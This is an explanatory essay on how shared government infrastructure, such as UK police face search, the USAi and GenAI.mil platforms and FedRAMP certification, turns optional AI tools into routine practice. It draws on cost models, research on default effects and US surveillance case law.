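# How Shared Public Infrastructure Turns Optional AI Capabilities into Default Practice

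## What is shared public infrastructure, and when does an AI tool become a default?

Shared public infrastructure is a database, platform, computing facility or contract that one public body provides and many others can use. Governments have long supplied records systems and office software this way. They now supply artificial intelligence (AI) tools through the same channels, including face search inside a national police database, chatbots on a defence ministry's own website, and discounted licences that any federal agency may order. Nobody has to use these tools at first, but some have become so ordinary that staff would need a reason not to use them. Others have spread slowly even though they cost their users almost nothing.

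Police face search in Britain shows how much the way a tool is supplied can matter. The technique, which police call retrospective facial recognition, compares a picture of an unknown person, such as one from a shop camera or a doorbell, with stored photographs of people police have arrested. London's Metropolitan Police bought a system for it. The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), which must approve the force's large purchases, allowed it to seek bids in January 2021 (MOPAC, 2021). MOPAC's *Retrospective Facial Recognition System* (2021) describes the steps that followed. The force invited three suppliers to compete and received two bids. Its lawyers advised on human rights, data protection and equality law, and bidders had to pass an assessment against the force's legal equality duty. Staff drafted an equality assessment, planned a data protection assessment and arranged to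 attend a session of the London Policing Ethics Panel. In August 2021 the deputy mayor approved up to £3.084 million, with service to begin in early 2022.

It did not begin then. According to MOPAC's *Retrospective Facial Recognition (RFR)* (2023), by December 2023 the software had been found not to fit the force's technical environment, and completion had slipped by about two years. The project needed up to £3.242 million on top of the £1.951 million already approved, which brought its funding to £5.193 million.

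Britain's Police National Database pools intelligence from every police force in the country. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, added face search to it in 2013 and bought the algorithm, according to its *Summary* (2025) of an independent accuracy test. Forces with access therefore had no supplier to choose or contract to negotiate, though they did need trained operators to check by eye the candidates that the algorithm returns. By December 2025, forces and other agencies were running about 25,000 face searches a month.

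The two routes differ in entry cost, meaning the money, time and reviews an agency needs before it first uses a tool. Much of this comes from approval steps, the points at which a named person or body must agree before an agency buys a tool, switches it on or uses it. The comparison is imperfect because the £5 million covers an additional capability as well as the price of going alone. The Metropolitan Police already had the national search and was paying for an updated search over its own image libraries.

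### What governments share

A shared database provides both the data and the tool to search it. Britain's police database holds about 19 million custody photographs, far more than one force could gather, so a search can find people the local force has never arrested. Each force that contributes records makes the search more useful to the rest.

A common platform is a single site or system that gives many organizations access to the same software. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys and runs shared services for the US federal government, opened USAi. Agencies could use it to try models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI before buying any of them, according to Washington Technology's *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government*. GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, called USAi "infrastructure for America's AI future".

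Public computing power is further removed from daily work. Researchers can apply for time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that the British government paid for and that few universities could afford. They can build or run AI models on it, and they decide how to use it.

Public bodies can share the paperwork of purchasing. One body tenders a framework contract once, on fixed terms, and several can then buy from it; each purchase is a call-off. Even the Metropolitan Police bought face search this way, through an existing framework between an IT reseller and a police purchasing unit in the East Midlands. The framework named the force as an eligible buyer, so a small competition within it was enough. Cooperative purchasing works similarly between governments of equal standing. Under NASPO ValuePoint, a scheme that US state procurement officials run, one state leads a tender and other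 states can join the resulting contract. Central government can also negotiate for everyone at once, as GSA does through its OneGov programme, where it added discounted, pay-by-use access to ChatGPT in September 2026. Alternatively, it can provide money. In October 2024 the Home Office offered the Metropolitan Police a grant of £800,000 for a pilot of fixed cameras with live face recognition, which MOPAC (2024) accepted.

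These arrangements differ greatly in how close they bring a tool to the person who might use it. A database or platform can put the tool on that person's screen. A framework contract only allows agencies to buy from it, and an agency can go years without doing so.

### From possible to required

It helps to divide the path into stages, each with a sign that an outsider could look for.

| Stage | What it means | Observable sign |
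|---|---|---|
| Possible | The technology works | A supplier sells it, or a trial has succeeded |
| Permitted | Law and internal rules allow its use | A published policy, legal opinion or signed approval |
| Provided | Staff can open it without a further purchase | Live accounts, or a new function in a system they already have |
| Routine | Staff use it in ordinary cases without a special decision | Steady usage figures across many units |
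| Expected | Superiors want it used and notice when it is not | Targets, instructions, questions about non-use |
| Required | A rule makes use compulsory | A law or binding procedure, with a consequence for omission |

Officials announcing a launch tend to confuse access with routine use, because the number of people who can open a tool is large and available on the first day. GenAI.mil, the chatbot site of the US defence department (which now calls itself the Department of War), opened in December 2025 to a workforce of about three million. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the site had 1.7 million users nearly nine months later. That is a high share, about 57 per cent, but more than a million people with access were not counted as users, and the total does not distinguish daily users from people who looked once.

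British face search showed the same gap between access and use, even after a much longer period. In the Home Office's *Letter to police on AI-enabled facial recognition searches*, published in October 2023, the policing minister, Chris Philp, told chief constables that every force used the technique to some extent but that use was "very variable" between them. Essex had recently run the most searches per officer on the national database. The Home Office had given every force the same search function ten years earlier, so something other than access still determined how often officers used it. Adoption of USAi was slower still. It was open to all federal agencies from its launch, but MeriTalk (2026) reported that a little over 25 were taking part by June 2026, with GSA planning to add 60 more by the end of the year.

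Tools also do not move through the stages in order. In his letter, Philp encouraged "routine use" across the whole range of crimes, said he expected all forces to use face search to its full potential, and set a goal of doubling the number of searches to more than 200,000 by May 2024. He stated this expectation while practice was still uneven, to make it more consistent. At the Pentagon, the expectation came on the day the tool launched. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whose message launching GenAI.mil said, "I expect every member of the department to log in". Stated expectations are therefore good evidence of what superiors want, but not of what staff do.

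Hegseth's wording comes close to the last stage, "required", but neither Lopez nor Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions a penalty for not using the tool. A clear example has to come from outside AI. Employers use E-Verify, a US federal database, to check that a new hire may legally work. Most employers can choose whether to use it, but Arizona has required its employers to do so since 2008.

Tools can also become less accessible. USAi was free at first, but in April 2026 GSA was preparing to charge for it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026). GSA later notified agencies that the free trial had ended and that rates would follow. An agency without a budget line for USAi may lose the tool unless it buys access.

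### Two meanings of "default"

People use "default" to mean either a setting or a practice. A default setting is the option a system applies unless someone changes it. A default practice is a way of working so routine that people need a reason not to follow it. An administrator can change a setting in an afternoon, but no single person can end a practice that is built into training courses, habits and the questions supervisors ask.

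Glenn Parham, formerly the Pentagon's technical lead for generative AI, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce* that NIPRGPT, an earlier chatbot from the Air Force Research Laboratory, became so big because "by default, everyone at DOD had access". By contrast, when GSA announced that USAi was available to every federal agency, it asked agencies that wanted the platform to request access. In police face search, the function is available by default, but an operator has to submit an image to run a search.

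A setting can become a practice in small steps. People who already have access to a tool can try it without permission or a budget, and they tend to stay with whatever option already applies. Some find a use for it and tell colleagues. Trainers add it to the course for new recruits, who never learn the older method. Managers start to assume that everyone has it when they set deadlines. Eventually, an investigator who has not run a face search has to explain why, although no one decided that every investigation should include one.

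Any of these steps can fail. On the day GenAI.mil appeared, staff computers showed a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI". Quiroz-Gutierrez, drawing on reporting by the news site DefenseScoop, describes a senior army official and office colleagues who wondered whether hackers had put it there. Hegseth's memo and videos on social media showed that it was legitimate. Parham's explanation also needs some caution. Public interest in chatbots was rising everywhere as NIPRGPT spread, so universal access does not fully explain the tool's growth.

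### When infrastructure disappears from view

Sociologists of technology use "infrastructure" more strictly than procurement officials do. In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) argued that the useful question is *when* something is an infrastructure, because the answer depends on who is using it and for what. A cook relies on the water supply to make dinner, while a plumber's job is to work on it. On this view, a system that a ministry has paid for and launched becomes infrastructure for a particular group only once they can rely on it without thinking about it.

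Star and Ruhleder list eight features of infrastructure, among them wide reach, common standards and a familiarity that newcomers acquire as they join a group. Three others are most relevant to AI tools. Builders add new infrastructure to an installed base, the systems and habits already in place, and inherit its strengths and limits. Regular users take infrastructure for granted, and they notice it mainly when it breaks.

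The British cases fit this quite well. The Home Office could add face search cheaply because forces already shared a database and already photographed people in custody. For the Metropolitan Police, the installed base was an obstacle, because the software it had bought would not work with the technologies the force prescribes for all its systems. Liberty Investigates' *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* reports that 13 of the 45 territorial forces in the UK denied having used retrospective face search in 2022, although Home Office figures showed that they had run thousands of searches between them. Campaigners saw secrecy, but it is at least as possible that the forces took the tool for granted and whoever answered did not know it had been used, since a force that had bought nothing would have no contract or business case on file.

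Star and Ruhleder studied the Worm Community System, a digital library and publishing tool for some 1,400 biologists who worked on one species of worm. Over three years they interviewed and observed more than 100 of the biologists at 25 laboratories. Most said they liked the system and found it easy to use, but most had not signed on. Many turned to the early World Wide Web, and the system never became the community's central resource. This is one case, from a period when the internet was changing quickly, and the biologists were free to ignore the software, unlike a soldier ordered to use a tool by a memo from the defence secretary. But it shows that a system can have its users' approval, close consultation and central provision and still not come into routine use.

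### The claim to test

Together, these pieces suggest a three-part explanation. When a public body supplies an AI tool centrally, it lowers the cost of each further use, makes the tool look already approved, and shapes later oversight. Any one of these could be true without the others.

GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* says that security, compliance and technical barriers made it difficult for federal staff to adopt AI before there was a shared platform. GSA built the platform, so it has an incentive to describe the problem as one a platform solves, but the Metropolitan Police's three years of approvals and overruns support its account. A central supplier pays most of the entry cost once, leaving other agencies with little beyond the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more use once the tool is in place. Cost doesn't fully explain adoption, however, because if it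 did, agencies would have taken up the free USAi much faster.

The second part concerns what people infer from finding a tool inside an official system. They may reasonably suppose that somebody has checked it. In London somebody had, because equality performance was a pass-or-fail condition of the tender. Users of the national database inherited the Home Office's choice of algorithm, and ministers did not commission an independent test until the winter of 2023, about ten years after the search was introduced. The results, published by the Home Office in December 2025, showed that in a limited set of circumstances the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups. The Home Office replied that trained staff review every match and that it had bought a replacement. The search had therefore appeared to be approved long before this evidence existed. Central supply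 does not automatically confer trust, however. The official label on the GenAI.mil pop-up made people suspicious until their own chief vouched for it.

Oversight is the hardest part to establish. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published in November, the government announced that it intends to legislate specifically for police use of these technologies and to create an independent body with powers to enforce standards. By then the search had been in the national database for 13 years and every force was using it. Ministers were deciding the terms on which the practice should continue, and they listed supporting the adoption of new biometric tools as one purpose of the law. This timing is consistent with early central supply having narrowed the later choice, but also with Parliament merely being slow, as it often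 is with technologies that nobody supplies centrally. The planned law will also cover tools other than the database search. Better evidence would come from whether the people making the decisions treated the existing volume of searches as a reason to keep searching.

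## How does central supply make one more use cheaper?

Most of the saving comes before the first use. Suppose an agency is deciding whether to buy a tool by itself and expects to use it n times. Each use brings the agency a benefit b, such as staff time saved, and has a marginal cost c, such as a fee and an operator's attention. The agency must also pay the entry cost F before it can start. Buying the tool is worthwhile if

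n(b − c) > F

and the agency breaks even at F/(b − c) uses. A central supplier takes over most of F and leaves each agency a smaller entry cost, f, so the break-even number falls to f/(b − c).

The figures in this example are invented. A face search is worth £6 to a police force and costs it £1, so b − c is £5. Setting up its own search system costs a force £200,000, while connecting to a national system costs £5,000. The force needs 40,000 searches to break even with its own system and 1,000 with the national one. If it expects to run 10,000 searches, it would lose £150,000 by setting up its own system and gain £45,000 by joining the national one.

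The marginal cost is £1 either way. Central supply reduces the cost of the first search, and therefore the average cost. Over 1,000 searches, the force would pay £201 per search if it bought alone and £6 if it joined. Taxpayers can save too. Forty forces buying separately would spend £8 million on entry. If the centre spends £1 million doing the work once for everybody, the total is £1.2 million, including the £5,000 that each force still pays.

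Once a force has joined, f is already spent, and an officer deciding whether to run a search only has to compare b with c. Searches worth £2 each now go ahead, although a force would have needed 200,000 of them to justify buying its own system. A supplier can also lower c by charging a flat fee or nothing.

GSA did so during the free trial of USAi. Since September 2026, agencies have paid a platform fee plus the cost of what they use, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). The slow take-up of the free version fits the model only if agencies expected little benefit, or if f included things other than money, such as the staff time needed to apply and write local rules. Both explanations are plausible. An agency that has never used a tool can only guess at b, so one advantage of central supply is that a low f makes it easier to find out.

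### Harm to others, and the price of leaving

Both b and c count only effects on the agency, so they leave out the harm to a wrongly identified man who spends a night in a cell, unless he sues. Let h be the average harm to outsiders per search. If h is £7, again an invented figure, the force with 10,000 searches still gains £45,000 by joining the national system but does £70,000 of harm to other people. The public is then £25,000 worse off, before counting what the centre spent. If h is only £1, the same decision leaves the public £35,000 better off. The force joins in both cases because its own gain is the same.

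A cheaper entry cost therefore doesn't show whether a use is justified. The old entry cost also did little to screen out harm, because whether it deterred a force depended only on how often the force expected to use the tool. At £200,000, it would have kept a small force from buying either the harmful version or the harmless one, while a force expecting 60,000 searches would have bought either.

Harmon (2015), in *Federal Programs and the Real Cost of Policing*, described a similar gap in the United States. Dozens of federal statutes let agencies give money and power to local police, which makes public safety cheaper for local communities. But officials design and evaluate these programmes without counting harms that don't appear in budgets, such as lost privacy and autonomy. Harmon accepts that such harms are often worth the added security, but she objects that nobody weighs them when deciding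 what to subsidize.

The model also needs a change to describe what happens when a subsidy ends. Suppose a tool is worth £50,000 a year to an agency before fees, and its entry cost, spread over the years the agency expects to use it, is £10,000 a year. The agency will join if the annual fee is below £40,000. Once it has joined, it cannot recover the entry cost, and leaving would mean training staff in another method, moving the records and rewriting the procedures. If these switching costs are equivalent to £15,000 a year, the agency will stay until the fee passes £65,000.

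If the fee is between £40,000 and £65,000, whether the agency has the tool depends on whether it had already adopted it. A supplier that normally charges £60,000 could offer the first year at £30,000. The agency would join, and after the discount ended it would be locked in, paying £60,000 for a tool worth £50,000 to it.

A careful agency would expect this and be suspicious of the first-year price. The gap is also narrower where switching is easy, as it may be between two chatbots that do much the same job. But even with no switching cost, the agency would stay until the fee reached £50,000, because it has already paid the entry cost. USAi's move from free to paid is a current example, but it is too recent to show how many agencies will leave.

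### What the entry cost pays for

An agency that buys a tool alone pays an entry cost that covers several kinds of work. A second agency buying the same tool will repeat some of that work needlessly, but other parts involve questions that only the second agency can answer.

| Part of the entry cost | Work a second agency merely repeats | Questions it has to answer for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | Writing a specification, checking the same suppliers | Does it need the tool at all, and what would it give up to pay for it? |
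| Security authorization | Testing the same software against the same standards | How sensitive are its own records, and who will see them? |
| Legal review | Reading the supplier's terms, researching general law | Do its powers cover the uses it has in mind, and whom will they affect? |
| Training | Writing the course | When should its staff distrust the result? |

At a webinar in October 2026, Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, said that agencies had been "solving the same problems over and over and over again in different ways", according to FedScoop. USAi spares them months of work on an "authority to operate", the formal decision by which a US agency accepts a system's security risks, and lengthy trials that can be out of date by the time they finish. GSA handles the buying and testing, which he called "boring", so that agency teams can "rapidly turn the key". He was promoting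 a service that agencies now have to pay for, but it does waste money to test the security of the same software forty times, or to spend six months trialling a model that its maker replaces in month four.

An agency also learns from a trial whether a tool works on its own cases. When London's police bought face search, drafting the tender documents was mostly repetition, but the equality assessment and the session with an ethics panel gave people a chance to object. The same project budget paid for the drafting and the reviews. A central supplier that takes over all of F can remove these chances to object along with the paperwork, without anyone deciding they were unnecessary.

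Whether this is a loss depends on how good the central review is. If a tool has a hidden flaw and 40 agencies each have an independent one-in-ten chance of finding it, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one will. But an average of 36 agencies will still adopt the tool unless they hear about the flaw from those that found it. A central review with an 80 per cent chance of finding the flaw would cut that average to eight, though there would be a one-in-five chance that all 40 adopt the tool. If the central body does not check for flaws, as the Home Office for years did not with its police search, each of the 40 agencies may assume that it has.

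### The price of following someone

Surveillance offers some of the best evidence of what happens when a use becomes cheap, because two researchers estimated its cost. They were responding to *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 US Supreme Court case in which police had fixed a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to conduct a search. All nine justices agreed that this was a search, but for different reasons. Five relied on the physical act of attaching the device. Five, including one from the first group, thought the long period of tracking itself invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy.

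Justice Samuel Alito based his separate opinion on the cost of surveillance. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, so police would have done it only in an unusually important case. He gave no figures and did not specify when tracking became too long, but he said the police had crossed that line before the end of the fourth week.

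Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated the cost of an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour by dividing average pay and benefits of about $131,000 a year by 2,600 working hours. They then worked out how many agents each surveillance method needs and added running costs such as fuel and phone-company fees.

| Method | Cost per hour, one day | Cost per hour, 28 days | Total, 28 days |
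|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 | $33,600 |
| One car, two agents | $105 | $105 | $70,560 |
| Five agents on foot, covertly | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars, covertly | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper, followed by car | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| "Stingray" (a fake phone mast), followed by car | $105 | $105 | $70,560 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from a phone company | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

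A beeper saves some labour, but agents still have to follow its signal. A GPS tracker costs $200 for two agents to spend an hour fitting it and an hour removing it, plus a $40 monthly fee. Each investigation has this small entry cost, and almost all of it comes with the decision to start. Police who have tracked a car for three days pay practically nothing to track it for another 25, so they have little financial reason to stop.

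Central supply also increases capacity. After *Jones*, the FBI had to get warrants for about 3,000 trackers then in use or switch them off. Covertly tailing 3,000 people, with five agents for each, would have required 15,000 agents. The FBI had 13,785, so it could not have afforded to follow them all this way.

Bankston and Soltani proposed, as a rule of thumb for courts, that using a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. Covert pursuit by five cars costs about 2.6 times as much as using a beeper, which fits the 1983 decision in *United States v. Knotts* that following a beeper on public roads was not a search. A month with a beeper costs nearly 300 times as much as a month with a GPS tracker, which fits *Jones*. They called the factor of ten "somewhat arbitrary" and offered cost as a supplement to existing law.

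Bankston and Soltani answered the possible objection that such a rule punishes the police for being efficient by saying that they welcome better policing but want a legal limit where a sudden fall in cost has removed a practical one. The baseline is a harder problem. They compare each technique with the previous generation of technology, so two successive ninefold falls would reduce the cost 81-fold without breaking the rule. They also leave out equipment because police spread its cost over many cases. This suits an officer's decision about the next case, which depends on marginal cost, but it makes their figures of little use for estimating F. A shared camera network may be expensive to build and still cost almost nothing per person tracked.

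A warrant requirement would restore some of the lost cost, but agencies would bear it for each search instead of when they join. Suppose that applying for a warrant takes £100 of an officer's time, another invented figure. The officer will then run a search only if it is worth more than £101. The entry cost kept out small agencies, whereas a warrant would keep out unimportant cases, however many agencies have joined. A judge would also see the evidence.

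### How courts have adjusted

Kerr (2011) argues in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* that American courts have long made corrections of this kind. When new technology gives the police much more power, the Supreme Court tightens the rules to restore the earlier balance, and when technology helps criminals, the Court loosens them. Police may therefore search a car, unlike a house, without a warrant, but they need one to point a heat sensor at a house. Bankston and Soltani tried to make this theory measurable.

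Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objected that the theory does not easily explain many of the Court's cases or help with the most difficult ones. One difficulty is deciding which earlier balance to restore. Kerr replied in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* that courts can use any point before the technology changed and need not go back to 1791, when the amendment took effect. This makes the theory easier to apply but gives judges a lot of freedom, because a practice that has gone unchallenged for long enough can become part of the balance.

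In the heat-sensor case, *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court required a warrant at least while the technology was not "in general public use". Kerr points out that within ten years anyone could buy a thermal thermometer for about $50, and it was no longer clear that police needed a warrant. A steep fall in price can therefore take away legal protection under the wording of *Kyllo*, whereas it creates protection under Bankston and Soltani's rule.

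Kerr also thinks courts should usually wait until a technology has settled. Legislatures can write more flexible rules, and are less likely to act if they believe judges have dealt with the matter. An early mistake can also last a long time. The Court refused to treat wiretapping as a search in 1928 and did not reverse itself until 1967. Justice Antonin Scalia rejected this sort of caution in a 2010 case about a police officer's pager messages, calling changing times "a feeble excuse for disregard of duty". The cost model gives another reason to worry about delay. While judges wait, more agencies pay their entry costs, and those agencies will be harder to move than agencies that never started.

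In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained seven days of phone-company records without a warrant, showing which masts a customer's phone had connected to. The Court ruled that this was a search, partly because of cost. It repeated Alito's point that long pursuits had been too difficult and expensive to be common, and observed that police could now reconstruct anyone's past movements cheaply and easily. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* quotes Kerr describing equilibrium-adjustment as "now the Supreme Court's adopted methodology", based on *Carpenter* and an earlier decision about searching phones.

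Lower courts, however, did not make cost a test. Tokson (2022), in *The Aftermath of Carpenter v. United States*, found that judges mainly considered how revealing the data were, how much the government had collected and whether the person had disclosed them voluntarily. Judges could apply all three without knowing what the surveillance cost. The study covered 857 cases that cited *Carpenter* up to March 2021, according to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie.

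The Supreme Court returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Chatrie v. United States*, which concerned a "geofence" warrant, used by police to ask a company which phones were near a crime scene. After an armed robbery at a Virginia credit union, Google gave police anonymous data on 19 users within 150 metres, then more data on nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that obtaining only two hours of location data was not a search, and that users had chosen to share their data with Google. The Court rejected both arguments and held that police conduct a search whenever they obtain such records, however short the period. It left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid.

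The amount of phone location data no longer decides whether there has been a search, and using an ordinary phone service does not count as giving up one's privacy. The Court did not adopt a price test, but it stressed that police could look back at anyone's movements "with no real effort", and that it makes little difference if they then choose to look at only two hours.

Geofence warrants also show how much can change while people wait for a court to rule. Google's database was private, but it made each additional search easier in the same way a central supply does, since one company had already gathered the data and any police force with a warrant could ask for them. Google also agreed a standard three-step procedure with law enforcement officials, so later applicants didn't have to invent their own. It received its first such warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, although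 it is still uncertain how often the technique works. By the time the Court ruled, Google had moved the data onto users' own devices, and Google says it can no longer answer these requests.

Cameras that read number plates are the next test. Bloomberg Law's *Court Finds Norfolk's License Plate Cameras Are Constitutional* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge held that the network in Norfolk, Virginia, did not yet track the whole of people's movements, though such systems could cross the line "someday". The drivers who sued appealed, with support from the privacy group EPIC (2026). *Chatrie* helps them by rejecting the idea that a small amount of tracking is free of constitutional limits. It may also help the city, because the Court distinguished *Knotts* partly on the ground that the beeper in that case followed a car only on public roads, where plate cameras also stand. Under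 Bankston and Soltani's rule the drivers would already have won, because tracking one more car through the network costs almost nothing.

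## Why does a centrally supplied tool look already approved?

A central supplier offers reassurance as well as a lower price. Suppose two chatbots cost the same and do the same work, but only one is on a government list of certified products. Many officials would choose the listed one, often without knowing what the certification covered.

### What experiments on default settings found

The closest experimental evidence comes from studies of default settings, in which researchers give two groups the same choice but preselect an option for only one. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) cites a study of a company retirement plan. When the company enrolled new employees unless they declined, 86 per cent took part, compared with about half when they had to sign up.

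Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 datasets from 55 studies, covering 73,675 people. Making an option the default moved choices towards it by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice. The effect varied widely. People were clearly more likely to choose the default option in 46 datasets and less likely to choose it in two, while the other ten showed no significant effect.

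The researchers considered three ways a default might work. People may read it as a recommendation (endorsement), save effort by leaving it alone (ease), or come to see the selected option as something they already have, so that giving it up feels like a loss (endowment). Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each of these. Defaults had larger effects where endorsement and endowment were rated stronger, but ease made no detectable difference.

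That result is consistent with an explanation based on apparent approval, but supports it only weakly. The coders were judging study designs and had no record of what participants thought. The endowment result also weakened under a stricter calculation, and few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. Governments do vary that difficulty. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarized statement.

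The average is also in doubt. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a broader collection of "nudges", which change how a choice is presented without changing the options or their prices. Because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, the paper corrected for this bias, and the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that alter the structure of a choice, including defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43.

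Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected that an average across such different interventions means little. Maier and colleagues had found that some nudges might work even where the average was near zero. Jachimowicz and colleagues had tested for publication bias and concluded that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature, but they advised caution because the studies they analyzed differed so much. The 27-point figure may well be too high, and it doesn't predict how many agencies will adopt a particular tool.

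### From a person's choice to an agency's

Participants in these experiments accept the default by doing nothing, but an agency usually can't adopt a tool that way because someone has to request access, find the money and sign. The experiments therefore apply most directly to individual staff who find a tool already on their screens.

Endorsement is the channel that applies best to the agency itself. It depends on trust, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults worked less well on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Pentagon staff who mistrusted the GenAI.mil pop-up were in that position. Endowment applies later, once an agency has the tool and dropping it would mean a loss.

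Organizations also differ from individuals in ways that could strengthen or weaken the default effect. They take longer over decisions, write down their reasons, and employ lawyers and security officers who raise objections, all of which should weaken it. But officials also have to answer for their choices, which could strengthen it. If a centrally approved tool fails, the official who chose it can point to the approval, while one who chose something else has to defend the decision alone. Experiments on individuals cannot settle which influence is stronger.

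### Why public bodies copy one another

*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) argues that organizations in the same field now grow alike because of the state and the professions more than market competition. It describes three forms of pressure, coercive, mimetic and normative, and a central supplier can exert all three.

Coercive pressure comes from bodies that an organization depends on for money or legal authority. A directive to adopt a technology is the obvious example. In 2011 the Obama administration's "Cloud First" policy required federal agencies to use cloud services, meaning software and storage that a company runs in its own data centres, whenever a secure, reliable and cost-effective option existed. An agency could still refuse a particular product, but it needed a reason to avoid the cloud altogether.

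Mimetic pressure is the pressure to imitate others, and it is strongest when an organization is unsure what works. A list of adopters gives it someone to copy. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which vets the security of cloud services for US agencies, runs a public website called the Marketplace. The site showed how often agencies had reused each product's authorization until July 2026, when FedRAMP removed those figures from public view (FedRAMP, 2026). In November FedRAMP nevertheless wrote that products from its pilot scheme had "already seen wide-scale usage across government", while admitting that it lacked the data to show this on the Marketplace, according to Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. An agency that reads this learns that others have adopted the products, but not which agencies or how many,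 so it has little basis for judging whether their needs resemble its own.

Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people who took the same courses and attend the same meetings tend to agree about what a competent organization does. According to *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025), GSA offers all its employees basic AI training and runs "Friday Demo Days", where staff present their projects to inspire colleagues to adopt similar ones. The training also covers responsible use and data privacy, so it could teach people when not to use the tool. Demo days are less likely to do so, since few people volunteer to present a project they abandoned.

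Agencies may also adopt the same tool at the same time because they have the same problem. DiMaggio and Powell argued that early adopters usually want to improve their performance, while later ones increasingly want to look legitimate. If that is happening, adoption should depend less on how useful the tool is to each agency among late adopters than among early ones, which suggests a way to distinguish a shared problem from a desire for legitimacy.

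Imitation can also make weak evidence look strong. To use invented figures, suppose half of all tools are sound, and a review passes 95 per cent of the sound ones and 40 per cent of the unsound ones. After one pass, the chance that a tool is sound rises from 50 to about 70 per cent. Five independent passes would raise it to almost 99 per cent. But if four of the five agencies simply accepted the first one's review, the chance is still about 70 per cent. An official who sees only a list of five adopters cannot tell whether their reviews were independent.

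### What a security authorization certifies

FedRAMP exists to let agencies reuse one another's security work. Congress wrote the programme into law in 2022, according to *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*, a 2024 memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office. A cloud company documents how it protects data and pays an outside assessor to check it. FedRAMP reviews the resulting package, and an agency that wants the service uses the package to decide whether to grant its own authority to operate.

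For years FedRAMP called its approval an "authorization", and many people took the word literally. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed new labels and described three common mistakes. Companies thought they had permission to operate across the whole government. Federal employees believed they could use any authorized service without asking their agency. Agency security officers assumed that FedRAMP or another agency was monitoring the service for them, and sometimes adopted it without reading its authorization package.

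FedRAMP's approval means the package contains enough information for an agency to make a decision. The grades attached to it describe how much information there is and, as the proposal put it, "do not indicate the security of the cloud service overall". According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, "authorization" later became "certification", and the low, moderate and high levels became classes A to D.

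| Signal | What it certifies | What readers may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP certification | The security package is adequate for an agency's decision | The service is secure, and any agency may use it |
| Another agency's authority to operate | That agency accepted the security risks for its own system and data | The risks are acceptable for everyone |
| "In process" on the Marketplace | A review has begun | Approval is a formality |
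| A place on a government purchasing list | The government has agreed terms and prices with the seller | The product suits the job |

None of these signals shows that an AI tool gives correct answers or that a particular use is lawful. Flock Safety, which makes licence-plate cameras, holds a class B pilot certification. The certification is relevant to whether outsiders can break into its systems, not to whether police should record where people drive. Separate federal rules on high-impact AI deal with effects on the public.

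The new names should help, but confusion persists. In autumn 2026, the search company Perplexity became the first to earn a full class C certification under the new rules. Will reported that the certification allowed GSA and the Department of Agriculture to use the product, but that permission has to come from each agency. In May, FedRAMP (2026) published a preview of the rules that required agencies to complete their own authorization before using a cloud service in a federal system.

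The rules give agencies a reason to defer, however. The law tells agencies to presume that a FedRAMP certification is adequate. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) therefore forbids them to demand extra information or materials from a certified provider unless the agency head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. They may still ask for clarification. This is close to a default setting for organizations, because an agency must justify asking for more but not accepting the package as it stands. The presumption prevents duplicate questionnaires, but it also makes the security officers' mistake easier to understand.

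### The fast track for chatbots

In August 2025 FedRAMP began to give priority to chatbots "designed for routine and repeated use by federal workers", in the words of GSA, which houses the programme. FedRAMP (2025) set five conditions:

- The product had to include business features such as single sign-on and control over who can see what.
- It had to keep each customer's data separate.
- At least five large agencies had to want it, or the council of federal chief information officers had to recommend it.
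- It had to be available through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's main purchasing list.
- The company had to be able to meet the requirements of FedRAMP 20x, a new and faster review, within two months.

ChatGPT Enterprise was first in the queue.

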